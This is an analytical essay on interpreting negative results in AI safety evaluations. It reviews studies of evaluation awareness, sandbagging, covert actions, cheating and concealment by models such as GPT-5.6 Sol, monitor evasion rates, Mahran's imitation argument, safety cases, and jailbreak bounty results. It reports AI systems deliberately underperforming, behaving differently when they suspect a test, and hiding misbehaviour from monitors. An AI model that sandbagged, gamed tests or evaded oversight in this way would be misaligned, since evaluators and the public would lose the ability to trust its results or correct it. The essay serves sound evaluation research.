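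Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 transcripts, including tests that developers now use before release. Questions that worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another, so the researchers chose up to five for each model from a list of 20. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

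They also found that models judged real conversations written by Claude to be more realistic than those written by other models. The writer's identity accounted for 11 percent of the variation in these judgements, when it should have accounted for none. A model that seems to recognise tests may therefore be responding partly to writing style.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that a model that can identify a test when asked may not have noticed it while answering the original question. Searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about testing will reveal only the awareness that the model puts into words.

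Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what six open-weight models wrote with their internal activity, which they read using a simple classifier called a probe. In each model, the probe could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But when the models answered 1,000 test prompts, at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness of being tested. The probe also poorly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention testing. The correlation was below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six it was no higher than for a random direction in the model's activity. The probe may have detected awareness that the models did not express, or only differences in subject and format between the two kinds of prompt.

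The UK AI Security Institute found a similar gap when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Anthropic published the results in the model's system card, the report a developer issues with a new model.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being in a test | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picked out the test from two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
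| Recognised a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 was much better than the older models at recognising tests, but mentioned testing much less often. A transcript with no mention of testing is therefore weak evidence that the model did not notice it was being tested.

The last row of the table is not a safe basis for estimating *h*. If a dangerous model hid only when it recognised a test, and recognised each one independently 45.5 percent of the time, it would recognise all ten tests in only about one case in 2,600. But its mistakes might not be independent, and it need not recognise any test if it behaves well whenever it is in doubt. The Institute warns that a model might wait for a setting where it is highly confident that nobody would catch it.

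### Whether recognition changes behaviour

In the first research on sandbagging, in 2024, van der Weij and co-authors instructed models to answer wrongly when the right answer might be dangerous. The models did so, although they readily gave the right answers under other instructions, as *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) recounts. The same researchers also showed that training could make a model do badly on chosen tests of dangerous capability while it kept its general performance.

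Later experiments replaced the instruction with an incentive. *Lessons from a Chimp* describes one in which a model had the goal of advancing mathematical research and learned that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half the questions correctly. It scored lower than it did without that information, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, asked Mistral Large to do its best but put a similar warning in a developer's note among its files, and it too underperformed. The researchers supplied the incentive in both experiments, so the results show that these models can sandbag, but not how often models do so in ordinary tests.

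Anthropic looked for sandbagging in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its real tests of Opus 4.6 for dangerous capabilities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the transcripts for signs of deliberate failure, and a researcher reviewed those it flagged. This procedure found no explicit sandbagging. By the rule of three, it would probably find explicit sandbagging in less than 0.3 percent of all such transcripts.

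Anthropic also looked for tasks on which the model had become worse during training, as it might if it had learned to hide an ability. It found eight among about 200. Anthropic could explain six, mostly by refusals or quirks of the test. It had no clear explanation for the other two, which related to weapons of mass destruction, but thought harmless variation was the likely cause. It acknowledged that subtle sandbagging which the model never put into words "could easily go undetected" by these checks.

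In tests of propensity, researchers have tried suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested to see whether it behaves worse. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, published a study of covert actions, in which a model secretly departs from what its developers want. *Xeno-Interpretability* summarises the study's finding that reasoning about being in a test can reduce covert actions, and that removing this reasoning can increase them. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a similar result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which in some cases became more likely to take misaligned actions when Anthropic suppressed its awareness of being tested.

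Anthropic ran a larger experiment of this kind on Opus 4.6, inhibiting several patterns of internal activity linked to awareness of testing and, as a control, some unrelated patterns. Inhibiting one of the awareness patterns moderately increased misaligned behaviour in automated audits, mainly by making the model more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from an operator. Inhibiting the others had much smaller effects. In separate tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes, misbehaviour stayed near zero throughout.

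These results have two weaknesses. First, Anthropic notes that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real criminal. Second, the inhibition was incomplete. In the blackmail test it almost eliminated remarks about testing, but a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words still found signs of awareness in a fairly high share of transcripts. The low rate of blackmail could therefore be partly due to the remaining awareness.

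Other studies have found little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and co-authors, which compared how often models complied with requests when they thought their answers were being observed and when they did not. The difference exceeded 1 percent in only five of 25 models. It also cites a 2026 study by Knecht and co-authors, which found that models' stated awareness of being tested had only a limited effect on their behaviour.

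Most models, then, probably do not behave very differently when they suspect a test. But this is not an estimate of *h*, because *h* concerns only dangerous models. A model with nothing to hide will behave much the same in a test as outside it, so a survey of such models is little evidence of how a dangerous one would behave.

Developers can instead argue that a model is not capable of hiding. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 lists among Anthropic's main claims that the model is "very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals" from an assessment like the one Anthropic carried out. In one relevant test, the model had to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. It succeeded in 18 percent of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning, and in 46 percent when it could plan in private. A model with those success rates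 would be unlikely to go undetected in a hundred consecutive attempts.

That argument depends on good evidence about the model's ability to hide, but a model that hides its abilities could also deliberately fail the tests of that one. Tests can also go wrong for simpler reasons. Anthropic tried to test whether Opus 4.6 could misbehave rarely enough to escape detection before release, but had little confidence in the result because it had elicited the model's ability so poorly.

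### Apollo's decision not to assess Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research received an early version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment but "high levels of verbalized evaluation awareness". It concluded that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take a long time to develop, so it decided "to not provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 at this stage". According to the statement, which Apollo co-wrote and Anthropic printed in the system card, the testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6".

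So Apollo declined to draw a conclusion in either direction, because the model's remarks about testing were an undercutting defeater. They made good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, without being evidence of bad behaviour.

Taken literally, "no evidence" is slightly too strong. Some misaligned models would misbehave even in an obvious test, and Apollo's results are some evidence that Opus 4.6 is not one of them. The likelihood ratio would be exactly 1 only if every misaligned model behaved well in such tests. But after a few days of preliminary work, the ratio was probably close enough to 1 that a favourable assessment would have misled more readers than it informed.

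The UK AI Security Institute did report that it found no instance of the model sabotaging safety research in three working days of testing an early version. It warned that awareness of testing complicated this result, and that a model might sabotage research only very rarely or wait for some trigger. The model remarked on testing in just 2.3 percent of interactions, so the Institute had less obvious reason than Apollo to discard its results. But the Institute's own recognition tests showed that a low rate of such remarks is little assurance that the model was unaware of being tested.

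### Mahran's argument from exact imitation

Apollo thought further experiments might help. Mahran argues in *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) that behavioural tests alone can never show that an uncooperative model lacks an ability.

The argument starts from which inputs an evaluator can tell apart. In Mahran's example, a judge marks solutions to problems with single-digit answers. Each of the ten possible answers can come with valid or flawed reasoning, so there are twenty kinds of solution, but the judge reads only the final digit and can distinguish only ten. An agent's partition, in Mahran's terms, is the division of its inputs into groups whose members it cannot tell apart.

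Suppose an examinee must send back a solution that looks to the judge like the one it received. An examinee that reads both the reasoning and the digit can ignore the reasoning and look like one that never noticed it. But an examinee that misreads 8 as 3 must reply in the same way to two solutions that the judge can tell apart, so it fails on one of them if the judge tries both. A pass therefore shows that the examinee can make every distinction the judge can, but it doesn't rule out that the examinee can make others too.

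The result for sandbagging follows the same pattern. Suppose a strong model, B, can distinguish every pair of inputs that a weaker model, C, can. Then B could follow a rule that makes it answer every input exactly as C would. If it does, no evaluator who sees only the answers can distinguish B from C. Harder questions do not help, because B answers those as C would too. Mahran concludes that a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, must assume the model's cooperation if it relies only on behaviour to show that the model lacks an ability.

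Every result is equally likely from B when it hides and from an honest C, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. But this applies only to models that hide. Clean runs still make it less likely that a model is dangerous and not hiding, and they can lower the odds of danger to as little as the prior odds times *h*. If *h* were 1 percent, clean runs could bring a 20 percent probability of danger down to about 0.25 percent. Mahran has shown that behaviour cannot provide proof, but this leaves open how strong the evidence can be.

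Mahran concedes that the second half of the theorem, which detects weak examinees, hardly applies to systems that can copy their input. Such a system can, in his sense, tell any two prompts apart, even if it understands neither. When it gives a wrong answer, it usually lacks the skill to use a distinction it can already make.

### How good the imitation would have to be

Mahran proves that the rule for imitating C exists but, as he acknowledges, not that B could work it out or follow it. B would need to know what C would answer, including C's mistakes, and compute those answers reliably.

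Cedar, the dishonest model trained to imitate a smaller one in the auditing game run by Taylor and colleagues, kept up the imitation on a question from a set it had never trained on. The question was how many musical instruments were in a list that included five trombones and four chairs. When the researchers unlocked Cedar, it could give the right answer, 11. Otherwise it answered 8, after a muddled count in the style of the small model, which answered 6. The imitation was inexact on this question, although two runs of the small model might also have given different answers.

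Cedar's imitation of an acceptable model fooled the auditors. Before they could train the models, they wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", the dishonest one, and they suspected all three honest models. Mahran's theory predicts such errors, because an auditor who looks for poor performance will flag models that are honestly weak, or merely odd, and will miss one that imitates an acceptable model well. Mahran recommends including honest weak models whenever researchers test a method for detecting concealment, since a method tried only on dishonest models can seem better than it is.

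Cedar's makers worked out the imitation for it, but models that have to improvise do less well. Mahran cites a 2025 experiment by Chloe Li and co-authors, who asked models to sandbag while a second model monitored their reasoning and answers. When the models did not know about the monitor, it missed 2 to 6 percent of the attempts that succeeded in lowering the score. When they knew and tried to avoid suspicion, it missed 16 to 36 percent, so it still caught most of them. Most of the models also became worse at sandbagging when they tried to conceal it, perhaps because the two aims interfered.

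The floor is permanent only if the model hides perfectly or its lapses are too subtle for the testers to notice. Suppose a hiding model has a 1 percent chance of giving itself away in each test, independently of the others. The chance that it has not done so after *n* tests is 0.99ⁿ, so the term *h* in the formula becomes *h* × 0.99ⁿ, which shrinks as *n* grows. If *h* is 0.5, it would take 390 clean tests to bring the likelihood ratio down to the 1/100 that Kaur's regulator needs.

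Testers may well miss the mistakes a model makes when imitating an honest one, because a flawed imitation looks like some other honest model unless they know how an honest model would behave. A hidden capability can be easier to detect. If a model that is pretending it can't break into a practice network breaks in even once, the testers know that it can without comparing it to anything.

### Changing the model before testing it

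The theorem applies only if testers don't change the model. Training changes it, and the trained model may no longer hide what it can do. In the auditing game, training on a single correct example raised the auditors' confidence that Cedar was dishonest from 25 to 96 percent. They had no time to try this training on Oak's hacking exercises, but later analysis suggested that it would probably have exposed Oak too.

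Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models in this way on the tasks in the test, even if they don't suspect sandbagging. Removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it, because the developer doesn't have to decide whether a higher score came from a hidden ability or from learning. But training a model not to refuse requests neither removed nor revealed the sandbagging.

If such training unlocked nine out of ten hiding models, it would reduce *h* from 0.5 to 0.05 and the floor from 11 percent to 1.2 percent. No one knows whether the true figure is that high, because a habit of hiding that arises in ordinary training may be harder to remove than a planted one. Training is much less useful for testing propensity, since good examples may change the tendency that testers want to measure.

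Tice and colleagues proposed a less demanding intervention, adding random noise to the model's weights. Noise should lower an honest model's score, but if a model is deliberately underperforming, the noise may disrupt that behaviour before it does much damage to the underlying ability, which would raise the score. They increased the noise in 100 small steps, repeated this with five random seeds, and divided the best score by the score without noise.

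This ratio was always higher for models told to underperform than for the same models under normal instructions. On one set of science questions, the sandbagging version of Phi-3-medium improved tenfold and the normal version by 3 percent. The gap was much smaller for Llama-3-8B on questions about hazardous knowledge, where the sandbagging version improved by 18 percent and the normal version by 7 percent. A classifier that used only this ratio was right 96.2 percent of the time on models left out of its training. If its false positive and false negative rates were equal, a negative result would divide the odds of sandbagging by about 25.

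Adding noise to the weights also worked on Mistral Large, which had underperformed without being told to. According to Mahran, its accuracy on 30 school mathematics problems rose from 66.6 to 100 percent in two runs with added noise. This was only one model on an easy task, and Tice and colleagues caution that the effect may be weaker on harder tasks, where noise may damage the ability as easily as the concealment. If noise doesn't raise a score, testers have another null result, and to interpret it they need to know how often noise reveals the abilities of models that hide them in other ways. They also need permission to alter the weights, which outside testers often lack.

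### Probes and varied evaluators

Testers can also examine a model's internal activity without changing it. In the auditing games, probes for deception correctly flagged a dishonest model on many tasks, but the double negatives that researchers had trained another model to use set off false alarms. The auditors would have done somewhat better in the first phase if they had relied on the probes, but they could not check the probes well enough to trust them.

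A probe that gives the same reading for two different internal states cannot show that the model fails to distinguish them. When Anthropic inhibited patterns linked to awareness and refusal in Opus 4.6, the model's scores on two sets of biology questions did not change significantly. This is some evidence that the model was not sandbagging on those questions, but only to the extent that sandbagging would have depended on those patterns.

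A different evaluator can help if it notices something that the others miss. In Mahran's example, the first judge and a second judge who reads only the reasoning can together distinguish all twenty solutions. Asking the first judge again adds nothing, and asking another model that misses the same things adds little. The two judges together could not distinguish a perfect imitator from an honest weak examinee, but they would make imitation harder, because the model would have to match its target in more respects.

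The most useful addition is a source of information that the model does not control, such as a system log that it cannot edit. Mahran shows that a model which controls one source can hide only what all the others miss, provided that the evaluator compares the sources and the others remain undisturbed. If the model in the network test reports that it found no way in, but the log shows that it opened a protected file, the contradiction exposes the model regardless of its written reasoning. Asking for a longer explanation would not add an independent source, because the model writes that too. But a log cannot expose a model that hides its ability by never trying to break in, because an honest model without the ability could leave the same record.

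## How developers argue from negative results to a decision

After a model has failed two hundred times to break into the practice network, its developer has to decide whether to release it and explain why. A developer who relies on those failures is making an inability argument, which claims that the model cannot do the dangerous thing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an argument of this kind, in which the model poses no unacceptable risk because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried.

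An inability argument usually forms part of a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers are supposed to keep each case up to date until they take the system out of service. Developers likewise need to update an inability argument as elicitation improves.

### From a failed test to a safe model

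Developers can rarely test the thing they fear. The network team cannot ask a novice to attack a real power company with the model's help, so it uses a proxy task, a safer and usually easier task that it thinks the dangerous one requires. Its argument then runs as follows:

1. A model that could help a novice break into a power company could also break into the practice network.
2. A model that could break into the practice network would have done so in the test, because the team elicited its abilities adequately.
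3. The model did not break in.
4. So it could not help a novice break into a power company.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but the team is rarely certain of the first two. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a dangerous model would have the proxy skill, and an 80 percent chance that the test would bring it out. The detection rate is then 72 percent. If the team initially put the chance that the model was dangerous at 20 percent, and harmless models always fail the test, the model's failure lowers that chance to about 6.5 percent.

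Some harmless models will pass a proxy task, because it is easier than the real one. If 30 percent of them pass, a model that fails has a 9 percent chance of being dangerous. A dangerous model is more likely to have the skill that an easy proxy tests, but more harmless models will also pass and look suspicious.

### A template for hacking

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) gave a detailed version of this argument for hacking in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They start from risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, a technical person with no training in hacking uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the AI model would not raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

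The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a hacker must find a string of characters hidden in a target system. To set the passing score, the developer needs to know how well people do without the model. Suppose that untrained people using only internet search solve 10 percent of the exercises and apprentices solve 40 percent. If untrained people solve 15 percent with the model's help, they are still well below apprentice level.

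Simple prompting may be enough to imitate a novice. To imitate a more sophisticated attacker, testers may have to keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further effort brings little gain.

Goemans and colleagues also list defeaters for the developer to answer. Commercial pressure may lead testers to choose tasks that the model does badly, and governments may keep some attack methods secret. A hostile state may have better fine-tuning examples than the testers do. Developers can partly address this by setting a low maximum passing score, so that a model that passed would still be harmless after some improvement.

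The template assumes some claims without evidence, including that poor elicitation and sandbagging are the only important reasons a test might underestimate a model. Goemans and colleagues also thought that the models of 2024 were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. Several experiments have now produced sandbagging, so a developer could no longer take that for granted.

No proxy task exists for an attack that nobody has thought of, so for such attacks the template relies on monitoring after release, a commitment to revise the safety case, and a plan for taking the model offline quickly. Goemans and colleagues concede that harm might come too fast for these measures, and that a developer would have strong incentives to keep the model on the market. If the developer had published the weights, it could not withdraw the model at all.

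### The assumptions a developer would have to defend

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) say the case that an existing model is safe rests on three assumptions: the evaluators have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm, a model that fails the proxy tasks would also fail the dangerous ones, and the evaluators have elicited the model's abilities adequately. They think developers might be able to justify all three when the danger is misuse by people, because evaluators then only have to find what an attacker could find.

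The assumptions are much harder to justify for a model that causes harm by itself. It might find a method that no human had considered, or reach its goal without the skill that the proxy task measures. For example, a model that was poor at capture-the-flag exercises might get into a network by persuading an employee to give it a password.

Developers also use null results from present models to decide whether to train stronger ones. They look for a precursor, an ability they expect to appear before the dangerous one, and go ahead with training if they don't find it. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind this practice. Besides versions of the first three, developers have to assume that the dangerous ability requires the precursor, that the gap between the two is wide enough for them to test a model in between, that they are tracking everything that makes models more capable,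 and that their forecasts are accurate.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers cannot at present robustly justify assuming a gap between a precursor ability and the dangerous ability it is meant to warn of, because a single underlying improvement might produce both at once. If they are right, failing to find the precursor is evidence about the model tested but gives much less assurance about its successor.

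### Removing reasons for doubt

A list of assumptions is more useful if the developer can show which of them it has checked. In *Eliminative Induction* (2013), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein proposed a way to do this for software and other engineered systems, using an idea that goes back to Francis Bacon. In an eliminative argument, people gain confidence in a claim by identifying reasons to doubt it and removing them. If they list *n* reasons and remove *i*, their confidence is *i*|*n*, read as "*i* out of *n*".

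Goodenough and colleagues give the example of a claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. Two null results support the claim. Experts reviewed the design and found no ambiguity, and the logs of trials contained no user errors. The paper lists six reasons for doubt. The experts may have reviewed an old design or done the review badly, the logs may be inaccurate, there may have been too few trials, and the users or the conditions may have been untypical.

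In the example, the developer has answered four of the six doubts, all except those about the users and the conditions, so confidence in the claim is 4|6. This is a count of doubts answered, not a probability of two thirds. Anyone could raise the score to 14|16 by listing ten trivial doubts and dismissing them. Goodenough and colleagues therefore care mainly about the doubts that remain, because the developer can use them to decide what to investigate next.

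The network team could make a similar list.

| Step in the argument | Reason for doubt | What might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is a novice attacking a power company | Attackers may have a use for the model that nobody considered | Review by security experts, including some with access to secret information |
| Such an attack requires the skills in the exercise | The model may be able to get in another way | Trials in which people use the model on realistic copies of company networks |
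| The model failed every attempt | The scoring program missed a success, or the team tested an old version | Independent review of the transcripts and a repeat on the final version |
| The team elicited the model's abilities adequately | The model lacked a tool, or was hiding what it could do | Positive controls, better tools and fine-tuning |

Goodenough and colleagues go further and claim that a successful test means nothing by itself and matters only for the doubts it eliminates. This is too strong, since the engineer who was unsure of her gas detector still learned something from its silence. Listing doubts is more useful for finding out why a detection rate might be low than as a substitute for estimating that rate.

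Even if a developer removes every doubt on its list, the list may be incomplete. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, describes confidence as "absence of doubt". But a developer with no doubts left has searched for problems with its argument and found no more, which is another null result. That result is weak evidence if the list was drawn up in an afternoon by people who want to release the model.

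### Who has to prove what

Two people with the same remaining doubts about a model can reach opposite decisions if they disagree about how to treat it until those doubts are resolved. If one treats the model as safe until someone shows that it is dangerous, the burden of proof falls on the critic or regulator, who has to produce an instance of the dangerous behaviour or other strong evidence. The other may treat the model as dangerous until someone rules the danger out, which puts the burden on the developer.

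The choice of default affects which tests developers want to use. Suppose a test catches only one dangerous model in ten. If models count as safe by default, the other nine will pass and go on sale, so a developer in a hurry has a reason to prefer this test to a better one. If models count as dangerous by default, passing such a weak test isn't enough to show that a model is safe, so the developer has a reason to improve the test.

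Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to publish their assumptions and justify them to independent experts. If the experts found the justification inadequate, development should stop, even if no test had revealed a danger. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold with very high probability.

Developers say they cannot currently justify many of these assumptions, so a strict version of the rule would stop much of the work on advanced models. Barnett and Thiergart accept this consequence. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely, or less bad relative to the harm from delay, will set a lower standard for ruling it out.

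Companies have often taken a position between these two. In May 2025 Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could help people make biological and similar weapons, but it applied stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule this out. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI similarly had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5's reasoning model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it treated the model as having reached that level, which it calls High.

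OpenAI later went through both stages with one model. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, which is above High. In September it designated the model Critical.

Under these policies, a developer that cannot rule out a danger may still release the model if it adds safeguards, so bearing the burden of proof restricts the developer much less than it would under Barnett and Thiergart's rule. But the developer then needs a different argument. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR described the change as one from claiming that a model cannot do dangerous things to claiming that it cannot do them "given we're looking at it super hard".

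That claim also depends on null results, because testers have to look for ways around the safeguards. When biologists with red-team experience wrote difficult prompts for GPT-5's reasoning model, the model gave an acceptable answer 92.1 percent of the time with its training as the only safeguard. OpenAI relied on automated monitors, among other measures, to deal with the rest. It did not retest those monitors for GPT-5 because it had already tested them for an earlier product.

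Transformer also quoted a prediction by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". He was right about some dangers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as High for hacking and for biological and chemical risk. But it places all three below High for AI self-improvement, so OpenAI still claims they lack one of the capabilities it tracks.

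### METR's case on GPT-5

METR studied GPT-5 for three weeks before the model's release in August 2025. According to OpenAI's system card, METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster, to seriously mislead researchers about its abilities or sabotage their work, or to be capable of rogue replication. A model capable of rogue replication can obtain and keep the resources it needs to run without human support. METR also expected these conclusions to hold even if models improved again by as much as they had from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5.

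A negative result supports a more robust argument when the model's measured ability is far below the dangerous level. METR estimated that GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. In its later report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR considered even 20 hours too low for catastrophic risk from the routes it was studying. By that standard, GPT-5 would still have been below the dangerous level if better elicitation had made its time horizon eight times as long. With a margin this large, testers don't have to elicit everything a model can do, but they do have to be sure they haven't missed most of it.

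METR also had reasons to think that GPT-5's failures showed real limits in its abilities. It identified at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never completed, and was confident that these failures were not spurious. It used an AI monitor to search 789 runs for sandbagging and found no clear evidence of it. But people who read the transcripts found that the model sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach accordingly.

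METR acknowledged that it had taken no rigorous countermeasures against sandbagging, so a sufficiently capable model could have defeated the evaluation. METR thought this unlikely, partly because OpenAI said it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and knew of no technique that would drastically improve performance. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), these answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

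The statement about techniques is a null result. It is probably useful, because OpenAI's researchers had more time and access than METR, but its value depends on whether they had looked and whether OpenAI reported what they found. When OpenAI gave similar assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, METR said it had not independently verified them and was assuming they were true. A false assurance would undercut METR's conclusion, but it would not show that the model was dangerous.

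METR addressed several other doubts about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by recalculating its estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes. The estimate rose to 3 hours 28 minutes when METR left out seven faulty tasks, and to 3 hours 50 minutes when it counted as successes the attempts in which the model cheated. Neither increase came close to changing METR's conclusion.

For the following six months, METR relied on a forecast that combined high estimates of the model's ability and of the rate of progress, and allowed for the possibility that OpenAI already had similar models in private use. The forecast gave a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, still below 20 hours. METR said the forecast would not hold if an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power broke the trend.

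### A judgement without a reliable measurement

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

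| Treatment of attempts in which the model cheated | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement, but it judged that the model could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, which both suggested the model was not far beyond its competitors.

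This is a reasonable way to estimate a model's ability, just as a doctor whose thermometer breaks can still judge that a patient with no symptoms probably has no fever. But the failed measurement added little to the estimate, and an argument from the trend is weakest for a model that departs from it. In November, METR had combined a forecast with a measurement that would probably have revealed a large departure. In June, it relied much more on OpenAI's figures to detect one.

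In its report on Sol, METR said that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and that it was reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported this. In an argument that looks like Earl Warren's mistake about sabotage, METR added that it might become more worried about catastrophic misalignment if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection.

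METR's reasoning is consistent, for the same reason given in defence of Warren's words. A clean record would make it less likely that a model has open faults, and so would raise both the probability that it is sound and the probability that it is hiding dangerous aims.

METR can reasonably be more worried overall if it thinks concealed aims are much more dangerous than open cheating. Sol's faults are also a kind of positive control, since they show that OpenAI's monitoring can catch some misbehaviour, but it might still miss a model that was better at hiding.

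METR did this work under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report. METR said that the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on private information. METR therefore advised readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The missing answer in Anthropic's survey

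Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy that those tests could no longer rule anything out. In its February 2026 risk report, the company argued that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that this argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

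The most important question asked employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 49 percent would have had to choose the same answer as one who thought it was zero, so even a unanimous result could not have shown that the risk was very low.

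Five employees at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that the employees had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. An accurate report would have listed 15 answers below 50 percent and one missing answer.

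Following up only the employees who gave worrying answers could also bias the result, though METR saw no sign of strong pressure. The survey's title and the wording of its main table suggested that Anthropic expected the model to fall short. METR also pointed out that a model could greatly accelerate AI research without fully replacing researchers, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. A correct answer to the survey's main question would not rule that out.

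METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. The lack of reports is fairly strong evidence that this had not happened in openly published work, because many people were using the model and would have had reasons to announce such a success. It is weaker evidence against a success that a company or government kept secret.

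METR expected Anthropic to correct its description of the missing answer, and published a second version of the review that reflected this. It also recommended more participants, more neutral wording and an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", which would at least let employees express the belief Anthropic wanted to establish.

### Results without a stated threshold

METR had found a fault in one report, but a critic who tracks AI companies' safety claims argued in 2025, when Opus 4 was new, that the companies' reports on dangerous capabilities mostly did not support their conclusions. He said the companies published scores and then declared a model safe, without explaining how the scores led to that conclusion or what score would have changed their minds.

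OpenAI's report on o3 described four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did well on one, and matched or clearly outperformed human experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that the model could not yet help novices meaningfully, though it was close. That may have been true, since answering questions is easier than laboratory work, but the tests gave no support to the claim that the model lacked the ability. Proxy tasks can support that claim only if the model does badly on them, and o3 scored well.

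The same critic found signs of poor elicitation. On part of a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, although METR had already obtained 0.51 from the model's predecessor. Anthropic warned that the scores were not directly comparable, but did not explain the gap. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 for one of its models on a research test, and later recalculated it as about 0.72 by allowing several attempts. The original figure greatly understated what a user could get from the model by trying several times.

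These criticisms undercut the companies' conclusions without rebutting them. The critic himself thought that one of Meta's models was not dangerous at hacking, although Meta had based that conclusion on tests with very poor elicitation.

Some later reports are better in the respects he criticised. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card lists the assumptions behind METR's conclusions beside the company's assurances, and Anthropic gave METR private evidence about its survey and let METR publish its disagreements. Whether his complaint influenced these changes is unclear. He asked companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, which takes little work. The network team could do this by writing down, before the first attempt, how many successful break-ins would stop the release.

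## Negative findings about AI systems that were later overturned

Since early 2025, AI developers have had to withdraw or narrow several claims that something was absent. Some of these claims followed long searches by skilled people, while others followed almost no search, because nobody had checked where the problem was.

### A universal jailbreak

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to give a harmful answer, and a universal jailbreak works on almost any forbidden question. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters meant to stop universal jailbreaks by screening what users send and what the model writes. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could defeat a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody got all ten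 answers with a single jailbreak.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing power, so Anthropic built a lighter version. In a test with 10,000 machine-written attacks, the new filters cut the success rate from 86 to 4.4 percent. Anthropic considered the new version about as robust as the prototype, but warned that it might not stop every universal jailbreak. From 3 to 10 February 2025, it invited the public to attack the new version, using eight questions about chemical weapons.

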